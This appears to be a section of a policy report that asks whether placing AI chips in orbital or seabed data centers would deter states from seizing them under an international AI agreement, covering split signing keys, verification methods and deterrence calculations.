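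The episode also suggests that estimates for orbital data centers may leave out a financing cost, because lenders who cannot repossess chips in orbit may charge more interest or ask for other collateral. The size of that cost is unknown, because investors in Project Saturn were financing chips that SpaceX intended to keep on Earth.

### A treaty for repossessing satellites

Lawyers have already designed a way for creditors to take over a satellite without bringing it down. The Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty, helps lenders enforce their rights over valuable equipment that crosses borders, such as aircraft. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organization that works to harmonize private law, sponsored it. In 2012, governments meeting in Berlin adopted a protocol to extend the convention to space.

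Article XIX of UNIDROIT's *Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2012), usually called the Space Protocol, allows a lender and a borrower to place a satellite's command codes with another person. If the borrower defaults, the lender can use the codes to "take possession of, establish control over or operate the space asset". UNIDROIT explained in a drafting paper that it had added command codes because they were "very relevant to the exercise of control".

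Another UNIDROIT paper describes a satellite owner's right to payments from customers as more valuable to a lender than the satellite itself, which is hard to repossess or use for another purpose. The protocol therefore lets lenders take over those payments too.

Several provisions are based on the fact that people on the ground control the satellite. For some court orders, the protocol treats a satellite in orbit as if it were in the territory of the state that registered it, a state that licensed it, or a state where its mission control center is located. When a borrower becomes insolvent, courts in a state from which someone can control the satellite may also have to help foreign courts.

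Governments kept the power to override lenders. Article XXVI lets a state restrict or forbid placing command codes with someone else. A state also does not have to enforce a lender's claim if doing so would conflict with its export controls or national security laws. AI chips are subject to American export controls, so even under the protocol the US government could probably keep a foreign lender from getting the codes.

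The protocol will have no legal force until ten states have ratified or acceded to it and an international registry is working. UNIDROIT's June status list, *Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2026), shows two accessions, by Paraguay and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Burkina Faso, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Zimbabwe have signed but not ratified. Neither the United States nor China has signed or acceded.

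UNIDROIT is still trying to persuade more states to join the Space Protocol. According to its *Implementation and status of the Space Protocol* (2026), a group that began work this year will write a practical guide and hold events for governments and companies. But fourteen years after the Berlin conference, the protocol still needs eight more states to take effect, so lenders to SpaceX cannot rely on it.

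Even a treaty in force would leave a problem for an AI agreement, because anyone with a complete set of command codes can use the satellite, and so can a government that coerces that person.

### Splitting the keys among states

The parties to an AI agreement could avoid this problem by dividing the keys so that no state can run the system alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979, based on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola.

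Suppose the secret key is 7. A computer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

It then gives each of five states one point on the curve:

- State A: f(1) = 10
- State B: f(2) = 15
- State C: f(3) = 22
- State D: f(4) = 31
- State E: f(5) = 42

Any three states can combine their points, work out the parabola and find that it crosses the axis at 7. Two states learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both of their points and crosses the axis at that key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, but the principle is the same.

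If the states rebuilt the key on one computer, whoever controlled that computer could copy it. Newer methods, called threshold signatures, avoid this because no computer ever has to hold the whole key. Each state uses its share to make a partial signature on its own equipment, and three partial signatures combine into one that the satellite accepts.

In a system with n shares where any k are enough, k states have to collude to seize the chips. To stop them from running, n − k + 1 states have to refuse. For five states:

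| Signatures required | States that must collude to seize the chips | Refusals that stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If three of the five member states must approve use of the site, a government would need two partners to seize it, and two states that disliked the agreement could not shut it down. Requiring all five would make collusion hardest but let any one member block ordinary use.

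The choice of states matters as much as the number. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of joining a seizure, the chance that at least three would join is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86 percent

But governments do not decide independently. If three of the five were close allies, they could act together, and the other two keys would give no protection. The United States and China would each want to be sure that the other could not bring together three keys.

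### What would the states sign?

Five governments could not approve every question from every user, so they would more likely sign the software that decides which jobs the chips accept and leave the operator to run permitted jobs. The operator would also need to keep its own keys for steering, because satellites have to dodge debris without waiting for the governments to approve each maneuver.

A refusal stops the chips only if they need permission to continue. If three states signed once and the chips then ran indefinitely, later objections would have no effect. The states could instead issue permissions that expire, so that the chips stop unless three states renew them. On a site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second, a seizer who got hold of a fresh permission and could get around the limits on jobs would have time for:

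- With a one-day permission: 8.6 × 10^24 operations, more than eight times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run
- With a one-hour permission: 3.6 × 10^23 operations, about a third of the limit

Permissions that expire sooner protect better against seizure, but they also make accidental shutdowns more likely. If a storm or a cyberattack cut off three states' signing systems for an hour, a working data center would stop. This shutdown would be easy to reverse, unlike a command that permanently destroyed the chips.

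The states could also require fewer approvals to stop work than to start it, for example by letting any two of the five order an immediate pause. That would make takeovers harder to sustain, but a hacker could interrupt everyone's work by stealing only two shares.

### Trusting the people who build the lock

Split keys protect the chips only if the hardware checks the signatures, so the states have to trust its makers. The chip maker could leave a hidden way in, by accident or on purpose. It also writes the low-level software that starts its processors. If it could replace that software without approval from the five states, a government that could give it orders might bypass all the states' keys.

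Mistakes in the operator's software could also give someone unauthorized access. The states could reduce this risk by reviewing the code, and by compiling it separately to confirm that the installed program matches it.

Assembly is another weak point. A worker could load different keys or connect a second radio that skips the check, and nobody could open the satellite after launch to inspect it. Engineers from all five states could watch the assembly, take apart a few randomly chosen finished satellites, and guard the rest until they were on the rocket.

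Five states could install the same locks on computers in an ordinary building for much less money, and the host state could not lawfully or technically start a new job without two partners. But if the host state took over the building, its engineers could replace circuit boards, probe the chips and keep trying to defeat the locks for as long as they held the site. An attacker on the ground can only send signals to a satellite. An undersea vessel falls between the two, because the host state could lift it and open it.

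Distance therefore adds protection to a lock, but how much depends on whether the coalition could disable a building on land before engineers defeated the lock. If the engineers needed a month and the coalition could disable the building within a day, moving the chips to orbit would add little. It would add more if the lock might fail within hours, or if the coalition could not strike the host state's territory.

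## Could treaty inspectors still check what the chips are doing?

Distance would keep inspectors away from the chips as well as the host state's engineers. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state must allow a challenge inspection within 24 hours. No state could admit inspectors to a satellite, and raising a seabed vessel like Microsoft's takes a full day and requires a calm sea. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to do most physical checks before launch or submersion and rely on measurements and records afterward.

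### Checks before launch or submersion

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, and physical inspection is among the few that governments could use now. In the factory, inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, look for undeclared radios and seal the computer's enclosure. They could also record a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.

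Inspectors could also watch the factory's exits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data center as highly feasible within two years, and cites START, a nuclear arms treaty, as a precedent. At a satellite factory, this monitoring would let the parties count the satellites that leave.

Inspectors would not have to open every satellite. If they choose at random, their chance of finding at least one altered satellite is about:

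1 − (1 − share altered)^(number opened)

Carrying 100,000 GPUs would take 1,390 Starmind satellites. If an operator hid extra chips in a fifth of them, inspectors who opened 14 of the 1,390 at random would have a 96 percent chance of catching the operator. If the operator altered only one satellite, the chance would be 1 percent, but one satellite's worth of extra chips would hardly matter.

Counting chips does not show whether anyone has tampered with their design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) cite a survey which concluded that no single technique can rule out tampering with a chip's design or manufacture by a highly capable adversary.

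A satellite's hardware can hardly change after launch. If the satellite has no docking port, nobody can add chips to it, so it will never hold more than it launched with. On land, inspectors would need cameras to be sure that no chips had been added. An undersea operator could swap chips during a repair, so inspectors would have to be present every time the vessel was raised and reseal it afterward.

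Software can change at any time, so the hash recorded in the factory is out of date after the first update. Splitting the signing keys among several states could block unapproved updates, but inspectors would still need evidence that the chips were running the approved program.

### How solar panels limit the computing

A satellite's solar panels limit its power, and outsiders can estimate their size. SpaceX has not published full specifications for its Starlink V2 Mini satellites, but analysts have used the satellites' brightness, among other evidence, to put their panel area at about 105 square meters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use that area to estimate the power, assuming that the cells turn 22 percent of sunlight into electricity and cover 90 percent of the panel. Press estimates for a Starmind satellite, 175 kilowatts shared by 72 GPUs, then give the number of GPUs:

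- Power: 105 m² × 1.361 kW/m² × 0.22 × 0.90 = 28 kW
- Power per GPU, including supporting equipment: 175 ÷ 72 = 2.43 kW
- GPUs: 28 ÷ 2.43 = 11.5, so 11 complete GPUs

This assumes constant sunlight and leaves no power for radios or steering. Batteries could run more chips for a short time, but they would not raise the average.

Better solar cells or more efficient equipment would raise the limit. Gaalema and colleagues report that a Rubin GPU alone uses 1.8 kilowatts and that the best panels they compare, a type used on the International Space Station, produce 407 watts per square meter.

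| Assumptions for 105 square meters of panels | Power | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Google's panel estimate, 2.43 kW per GPU | 28 kW | 11 |
| Google's panel estimate, 1.8 kW per GPU | 28 kW | 15 |
| Space station panels, 1.8 kW per GPU | 43 kW | 23 |
| Perfect cells that waste no sunlight, 1.8 kW per GPU | 143 kW | 79 |

The last row is a physical limit for chips that draw 1.8 kilowatts. The panels limit only the power supply, so a chip that does twice as much work with the same energy doubles the computing that a given panel can support. Running the chips cooler also helps. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU would use 20 percent less energy per token (the small piece of text a language model produces at each step) at about 30°C than at 85 to 90°C. They extrapolated this from one published operating point and say it needs experimental confirmation.

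The limit is also loosest when a satellite is new, because by Forethought's figures the operator has to launch about 50 percent extra capacity to allow for wear. That surplus could run undeclared chips in the early years.

### What a power meter on shore can measure

Inspectors could install their own electricity meter in an undersea data center's shore station. The meter would measure how much power the site actually uses, whereas a satellite's solar panels indicate only the maximum it could use. Inspectors would need a meter on every power source. At Lingang, for example, most of the electricity comes directly from the wind farm, so a meter on land would not measure it.

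Working out the amount of computing from an energy reading is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that energy monitoring is difficult when a data center mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

Inspectors could not tell from the meter or the panels what the chips were computing. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures Ansari cites. That averages 150 kilowatts, less than Northern Isles drew for its ordinary servers. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often tests based on power use raise false alarms.

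A sensor attached to a single GPU picks up much more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current about 200,000 times a second. He taught a program to recognize two permitted activities, running a small language model and sitting idle, and to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

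That false-alarm rate is too high for a large site. If it held for 100,000 GPUs, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour and could not investigate them by visiting the chips.

The method also depends on clean recordings of permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the program then missed one kind of hidden training completely. It still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors could supervise the first recordings before launch or submersion. If the parties later permitted a new kind of work, the operator would have to record it remotely and could hide training in the recording.

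### Signed reports, network taps and repeated calculations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how states use AI chips. The three technical ones are security features in the chips, taps on the network and sensors such as power meters. The other three, which need less preparation, are whistleblower programs, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These three would work less well for a remote site because no technicians work beside the machines, although the control-room staff might still report a violation.

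**Signed reports.** A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign a report of the software it has loaded. An inspector can check the report from anywhere. Nvidia's H100 already has a version of this for cloud customers. Ansari expects that governments could soon build on such commercial systems, but thinks a version that can withstand a hostile state still needs research. Securely counting a chip's operations is further off. Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips.

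Putting the chips in orbit would help inspectors because the operator could not physically attack them after launch. Ansari points out that the H100's protections were not designed to stop physical attacks. But if researchers later found a flaw in the hardware, nobody could replace the chips.

**Network taps.** In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that records a hash of all data entering or leaving a data center. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting it.

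Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration model in a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of forbidden computing out, but would not directly stop the computing itself. It works only if all traffic passes through it, so someone has to make sure there are no other connections.

This method would work well for an undersea vessel, because inspectors could put the tap where the data cable comes ashore. They would need to check the vessel for other links before it was submerged. Ground stations could not intercept the laser links between Starmind satellites, so each satellite would need taps on all its lasers and radios before launch.

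**Repeated calculations.** Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers they trust. Comparing the results is difficult because language models choose their words partly at random and different machines round numbers differently. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that gives both computers the same random numbers, and reports that it detects even subtle departures from the declared setup. The method has not been tested with speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which one model drafts several words and a larger one checks them.

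Small differences in software can also spoil the comparison. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of a program that skips the random draw when only one word is possible. If the inspectors' program doesn't skip it too, the two computers will use different random numbers for the words that follow.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to check fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The operator saves hashes of intermediate results, a customer picks part of the calculation, and a protected processor repeats it. Methods for checking a full training run are less mature and, according to Ansari, still need research. Inspectors would also need snapshots of the model. A satellite could send down a trillion-parameter snapshot in 80 seconds at 200 gigabits a second, the speed a NASA laser experiment reached in 2023. A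 1-gigabit radio link would take hours.

Rerunning the declared work cannot show that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest adding up all the declared work and comparing it with how much the site could have done, estimated from measurements such as its power use. Inspectors could make that estimate from the area of an orbital site's solar panels or from an undersea site's electricity meter on shore, but only roughly. If they could not account for 10 percent of the computing capacity at a site with 100,000 H100s, that share, equal to 10,000 chips, could reach the MIRI draft's limit for a training run in 1.2 days.

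| Method | Readiness | Is anyone needed on site? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Yes, before launch or submersion and at every lift |
| Total power | Usable now for rough estimates | No, but a seabed site needs a meter on each power source |
| Current sensor on each GPU | Tested on one GPU | Yes, to install sensors and supervise the first recordings |
| Signed chip reports | Commercial versions exist, treaty versions need research | Only to check the hardware beforehand |
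| Network taps | Design only | Yes, to install taps and rule out other connections |
| Repeating declared work | Tested for inference, needs research for full training runs | No, but it needs a trusted computer elsewhere |

### One large station or thousands of satellites?

A single large station would be much easier to count and watch. Gaalema and colleagues' 16-megawatt satellite would be 2.2 kilometers long, and an inspection spacecraft could stay near it permanently. But a station built from modules could grow, so inspectors would have to check every new module before launch. A mistake would also be more serious, because one 40-megawatt module could complete a banned training run in 17 hours.

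Inspectors would need a fleet of spacecraft to visit thousands of satellites. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) studied how to check 7,852 Starlink satellites for hidden nuclear weapons. He calculates that 69 inspection spacecraft could visit them all in five years, and that 17 could visit a random tenth of them.

Dawn-dusk orbits can make these visits harder. An inspection spacecraft normally saves fuel by changing altitude and waiting for Earth's equatorial bulge to rotate its orbit into line with the next target's. This doesn't work between orbits that keep a fixed angle to the Sun, because those orbits all rotate at the same rate. The problem is smaller if many satellites share a few orbital planes, as they probably would in a dawn-dusk constellation.

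Huber's spacecraft would fire a beam of radiation at each satellite and detect any neutrons from a warhead, but this would not reveal what a chip was computing. A visiting spacecraft could photograph panels, radiators and antennas, but inspectors could measure those more cheaply on the ground. Huber recommends other methods, such as ground inspection, for satellites that are hard to reach.

One station is better for inspection, but chips divided among many small satellites would be harder to capture.

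### Would public registration and tracking be enough?

The parties could learn from public records roughly how many satellites there were and where. The Registration Convention requires a state to report each satellite's launch date and place, basic orbit and general function, but not its chips or power supply. Public tracking is more current than these reports. Huber counts 16,946 payloads among the 44,964 objects in the catalog he used.

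Tracking could also show a spread-out constellation gathering into tight clusters, which might mean that its operator is preparing a large training run.

But neither source would reveal AI chips on a satellite registered for communications. If each of the 7,852 Starlink satellites in Huber's study had 105 square meters of solar panels and used all its power for computing, together they could run about 86,000 GPUs. The real limit is lower, since the satellites need power for their radios and some have smaller panels. There is no sign that SpaceX has hidden chips on them, but the parties could not rule it out from orbital data.

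Inspectors would need their own register of the number and type of chips on each satellite. They would also have to check ordinary communications satellites before launch, as well as declared data centers. SpaceX told the FCC that it plans to use different versions of its hardware at different altitudes, so inspectors would have to sample every version.

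## Would being out of reach deter a seizure?

Inspectors who detect a seizure do not thereby prevent it. A government that wants forbidden computing will hold back only if it expects to lose more than it gains. Seizure tempts a state when:

p × V > C + R

- p is the chance that the state gets computing it can use. Soldiers inside the building have not succeeded until the chips run the state's own programs.
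- V is the value of that computing to the state over the time before others stop it.
- C is the cost of the attempt, including troops, ships, hackers and the lawful work that the chips stop doing.
- R is the expected punishment, which is the harm it would do multiplied by the chance that others impose it. Sanctions that would cost a country $100 billion, with a 30 percent chance of happening, count as $30 billion.

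Distance mainly lowers p and raises C by making the hardware harder to take. It can also change V by affecting how quickly others could switch off or destroy the chips.

Analysts disagree most about V. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could completely dominate its rivals and might overcome their nuclear deterrents. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that advanced AI would not automatically bring this dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is right, two weeks of stolen computing would rarely be decisive.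 But a government acts on its own estimate of V, which may be high if the government is frightened.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a host state values each day of forbidden work on a site with 100,000 GPUs at 10 points and expects others to stop it after 10 days, so V is 100. It has authority over the operator, so p is 0.9. The attempt costs 5 points, and the expected punishment is 40 points.

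- Expected gain: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- Expected loss: 5 + 40 = 45

The state is tempted because it would gain more from a seizure than it would lose. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the gain to equal the loss.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Days before others stop it | 10 | 5 |
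| Cost of the attempt (C) | 5 | 50 |
| Expected punishment (R) | 40 | 85 |

Making the attempt more expensive helps least, because C has to rise tenfold to deter a seizure, while halving either the chance of success or the time available is enough. Time can also be cut the most. If the chips need a new permission every hour, the seizer's time drops from 10 days to an hour, a factor of 240.

A higher value per day could outweigh all of this. At 100 points a day, the expected gain is 900, and the state is tempted to seize the chips unless p is below 5 percent or others can stop it within half a day.

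The test simplifies in three ways. First, it assumes that computing gains value evenly over time. A training run that needs 12 days but stops after 10 leaves an unfinished model, although the seizer could copy its saved progress to other chips. Second, leaders may refuse a gamble that looks good on average. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that a high risk of losing a huge investment might deter a cautious government, but that fear or ambition could make leaders accept unusual risks. Third, the test assumes that a government loses nothing by doing nothing, but a government that expects a rival to seize chips first will disagree.

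### Five sites and the states they deter

| Site | Location helps deter | Location does little to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Land site in a host state | Foreign governments, if the host can defend it | The host state |
| Seabed site in territorial waters | Foreign governments, if the host guards the coast | The coastal state |
| Seabed site on the high seas | Nearby states and most navies, and possibly the operator's home state | A state that can protect the cable |
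| Satellites registered and launched by a great power | Foreign governments without the command keys | The great power |
| Satellites registered by a small state or international body, launched by a great power | Foreign governments and usually the small state | The great power, if it has authority over the operator |

The host state can send an order or a police unit to a data center on land within hours. A foreign government would have to invade, hold the site and keep the power on while its engineers worked, so C for that government would be the cost of a war.

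A foreign government can disable a data center on land much more easily than it can use one. On 1 March 2026, while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, which gave Iran no computing power. According to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), Amazon said two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and a drone landed near the third, in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the outages affected banking and payments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider.

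A seabed site in territorial waters is almost as easy for the coastal state to seize as one on land, because the state has authority over the operator and can occupy the shore station. The water matters only if the chips are locked and the state's engineers have to lift the vessels to reach them. Other states could stop the chips by cutting a cable instead of bombing a building, but they would have to enter the host's waters, and the host might treat that as an attack.

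On the high seas, no coastal state can claim the site, and lifting a vessel from deep water could be as slow and costly as the CIA's attempt to raise a submarine. The operator's home state could still order the company to run a forbidden job, but the vessel depends on a cable that may cross hundreds of kilometers of open water, and few states could guard all of it. If others cut the cable after three days, the expected gain in the worked example falls to 0.9 × 30 = 27, less than the expected loss of 45. The location can therefore deter the home state, which is best placed to seize the chips, provided that the vessel has no power source of its own. The home state might still be able to guard a short cable, and nobody has built such a site.

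For satellites registered and launched by a great power, the main risk of seizure comes from that power itself. A foreign government could not usefully capture 1,390 satellites one at a time, so its best hope is to hack the ground segment. If that has a 5 percent chance of success, its expected gain is 5 points. The great power can order the operator to run the job, and the satellites supply their own electricity. If others needed 20 days to stop a spread-out constellation instead of 10, the great power's expected gain would double to 180 points. For a large training run, slow links between the satellites would offset some of that increase.

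The great power is also harder to punish, because other governments may depend on its market, rockets or army, and they know it can retaliate.

Registration in a small state changes less than it seems to. Sanctions would badly hurt the economy of a country such as Luxembourg, and the country would need the operator's help to use the chips. If the operator is American, the American government would have to override another state's jurisdiction, which adds to R but hardly reduces p.

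An international body could do better if it employed its own controllers and no member had all the keys. The launching state could then refuse to launch replacements, but it could not give the satellites new work without hacking them or coercing several governments.

### Does orbit stop only outsiders?

The five cases mostly support the claim that orbit keeps outsiders away but leaves the launching state or the state of registry in a strong position to interfere. The launching state's advantage is easy to exaggerate, though, because blocking replacements works far more slowly than giving the operator orders. This distinction would not help the American projects, since one government could do both.

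Putting a data center in orbit does not stop hackers. A site on land can disconnect from outside networks while its staff repair the damage, but a satellite operator always needs a remote command link.

Putting chips in orbit protects them best against an invading army, so it would help a militarily weak host country most. A small country beside a powerful neighbor might be unable to defend a data center, but if the chips were in orbit and the control rooms were abroad, invading would not get the neighbor any chips. Large data centers in Texas or Guizhou already have a powerful army to protect them, and the main danger to them is seizure by their own government.

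The operator itself may have even less to fear in orbit than on land. Its p is close to 1 and its C close to zero wherever the chips are, but on land the police could end its use of them early by switching off the power.

### A prize that others can break

The best argument for remote sites is that other states may be able to disable them easily, which would make them less worth seizing even if seizing them were easy. In the worked example, cutting the time needed to disable a site from ten days to one lowers the expected gain from a seizure from 90 to 9, and even a government with complete authority over the operator would end up worse off if it tried. A threat to destroy an unstaffed satellite or vessel may also be more credible than a threat to bomb a building full of workers.

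Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a strategy on similar reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage can deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with secret interference in a training run, escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, and eventually extend to targets unrelated to AI.

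Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on keeping AI projects easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see a heavily protected data center as a serious escalation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists policies for people who favor MAIM, including building data centers far from important civilian and military sites so that sabotage would kill fewer people. Data centers on the seabed or in orbit would be more isolated than any in a desert.

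Some reasons to doubt that MAIM would work apply less to consolidated compute. MIRI argues that rivals could not tell when a company's ordinary progress had become dangerous, or when to respond. Seizing a declared site, expelling the inspectors or starting a banned training run would be a much clearer violation. MIRI itself recommends basing red lines on things that are easier to monitor, such as concentrations of computing power in data centers.

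Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that halting a program leaves a state about as badly off as having rivals sabotage it, since it loses the program either way. That argument is weaker under an agreement, because the host would already have given up the forbidden work and would lose its lawful medical, scientific and commercial work if others destroyed the site.

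Whether attackers could do enough damage is a harder problem. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI doubts that cyberattacks would do enough damage either. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In exercises where participants played the American and Chinese governments, sabotage slowed AI projects but did not stop them.

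Consolidation reduces the problem by gathering chips into a few places, and a constellation of 1,390 satellites undoes this. The poor-prize argument is therefore a much stronger case for one large orbital station, or a group of seabed vessels on a single cable, than for the scattered satellites SpaceX plans. To stop a scattered fleet quickly, a coalition would need remote shut-off codes or control of the fleet's data links.

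Other states also have to be willing to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that destroying data centers would dramatically escalate tensions between the United States and China, and that most past sabotage happened in wartime. In August 2026 CNAS was still urging American officials to hold an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. A host would have reason to doubt a threat to intervene if its opponents had not yet rehearsed doing so.

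Delaney has put rough numbers on this doubt for a case in which the United States races ahead and China objects. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

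These are one analyst's judgments about a world with no treaty. A declared site and a clear rule should make a response more likely, but not certain.

### When a fragile site invites attack

A site that is easy to destroy can also tempt someone to destroy it too early. Suppose a rival government suspects that the host is about to seize the chips. Let q be the chance that it is right, H the harm from a successful seizure, and D the cost of attacking the site, including the risk of war. An early strike tempts the rival when:

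q × H > D

Suppose H is 100. If the site is a staffed building on the host's territory, D might be 50, and the rival would strike only if it thought a seizure more likely than not. D might be only 10 for an unmanned vessel in international waters, and the rival would then strike even if it put the chance of a seizure at about 10 percent. These numbers are also illustrative, but in general the features that make a threat to destroy the site believable also make a mistaken attack more likely.

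Rehman and colleagues make this objection to MAIM. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so closely that it could easily misread what it saw. Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, whereas fragile data centers give an advantage to whoever attacks first.

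False alarms are likely both in orbit and on the seabed. A dragged anchor can cut off a seabed site without any government's involvement. Forethought suggests that satellites could power down and turn edge-on during a severe solar storm, to reduce drag from the expanded upper atmosphere. A moderate storm in February 2022 brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, which were still at only 210 kilometers. When tensions are high, a rival might mistake hundreds of satellites shutting down for the start of a seizure.

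Mazarr proposes dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure, and having the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. Resilience would reduce the reward for attacking first, but it would also make a seized site harder to stop, because a constellation that can survive an enemy's attack can also survive an attack by the coalition.

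Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that secret, well-protected projects would cause even more panic. They say gradual escalation and inspections would give governments time to correct mistakes. This is a fair defense of MAIM in an unregulated race. It is weaker in a treaty crisis over a large site, because such a site could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in an afternoon, leaving little time for gradual steps.

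Orbital sites would be safer if every site held chips from both the United States and China, because an attacker would destroy some of its own. With separate sites, either country could destroy the other's chips and keep its own. A shut-off that both sides could reverse would be safer still, because a government that suspected a seizure could pause the chips, ask questions and turn them back on.

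### Cheaper safeguards on land

The parties could get much of this protection on land, for example by dividing the chips among several states. If five states each hosted 20,000 of the 100,000 GPUs, a state that seized its share would need 58 days for a run of 10^26 operations at H100 speeds, instead of 12. In the worked example, its expected gain would fall from 90 to 18, less than the expected loss of 45.

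Dividing the chips among five hosts increases the number of parties that could seize them. If each host had an independent 2 percent chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. Allied hosts could also combine their shares. But a single successful seizure would yield only a fifth of the chips, and the coalition would still have the other four sites.

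Another option is joint staffing, in which technicians and guards from several countries would work at each site and could refuse illegal orders, raise the alarm and shut down the machines. A host that removed them by force would have to detain or injure foreign citizens, which would make its intentions obvious and its punishment more likely. But other states would hesitate to bomb a building with their own people inside. For a satellite or a sealed vessel, joint staff could work only in the control rooms.

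The most direct protection is hardware that stops unless several states renew its permission, because a host that took over the building would soon have to defeat this lock to keep using the chips. The next table uses illustrative inputs. It assumes that the host's engineers defeat the lock at once in 20 percent of attempts on land, and that an attacker defeats it in 5 percent of attempts in orbit, where nobody can touch the circuits. It also assumes that others need 10 days to stop the seizer on land and 20 in orbit. It ignores the small amount of work done before a permission expires.

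| Arrangement | Expected gain to the seizing state |
|---|---|
| One land site, no lock | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| Five land sites in different states, no lock | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| One land site with a lock | 0.9 × 0.20 × 100 = 18 |
| Five land sites with locks | 0.9 × 0.20 × 20 = 3.6 |
| One orbital fleet, no lock | 0.9 × 200 = 180 |
| Five orbital fleets under different states, with locks | 0.9 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.8 |

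With an expected loss of 45, either measure on land would be enough by itself to deter the host. With both in place, the computing would have to be 12.5 times as valuable before the host was tempted. In orbit it would have to be 25 times as valuable, so orbit doubles the margin of safety. At today's launch price, building in orbit would cost about $15 billion more than building on land. The same flaw could exist in every lock, though, so the real margins might be much smaller.

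Moving unlocked chips to orbit gives the worst result in the table, so distance cannot replace a lock. An orbital site, like a land site, would have to wait for good on-chip mechanisms. A coalition could start dividing the chips and sharing the staff now.

Putting data centers at sea or in space would add the most protection if the host were a nuclear-armed great power. Other states might never dare to bomb a data center in Texas or Guizhou, so a government there could expect to use seized chips for months if its engineers defeated the locks. It would have less time with chips in a seabed vessel, because others could cut the vessel's cable in international waters. But the great power would have to agree in advance to put its chips where rivals could disable them. If it were willing to do that, it could instead keep them in an ordinary building with a multinational staff in a third country.
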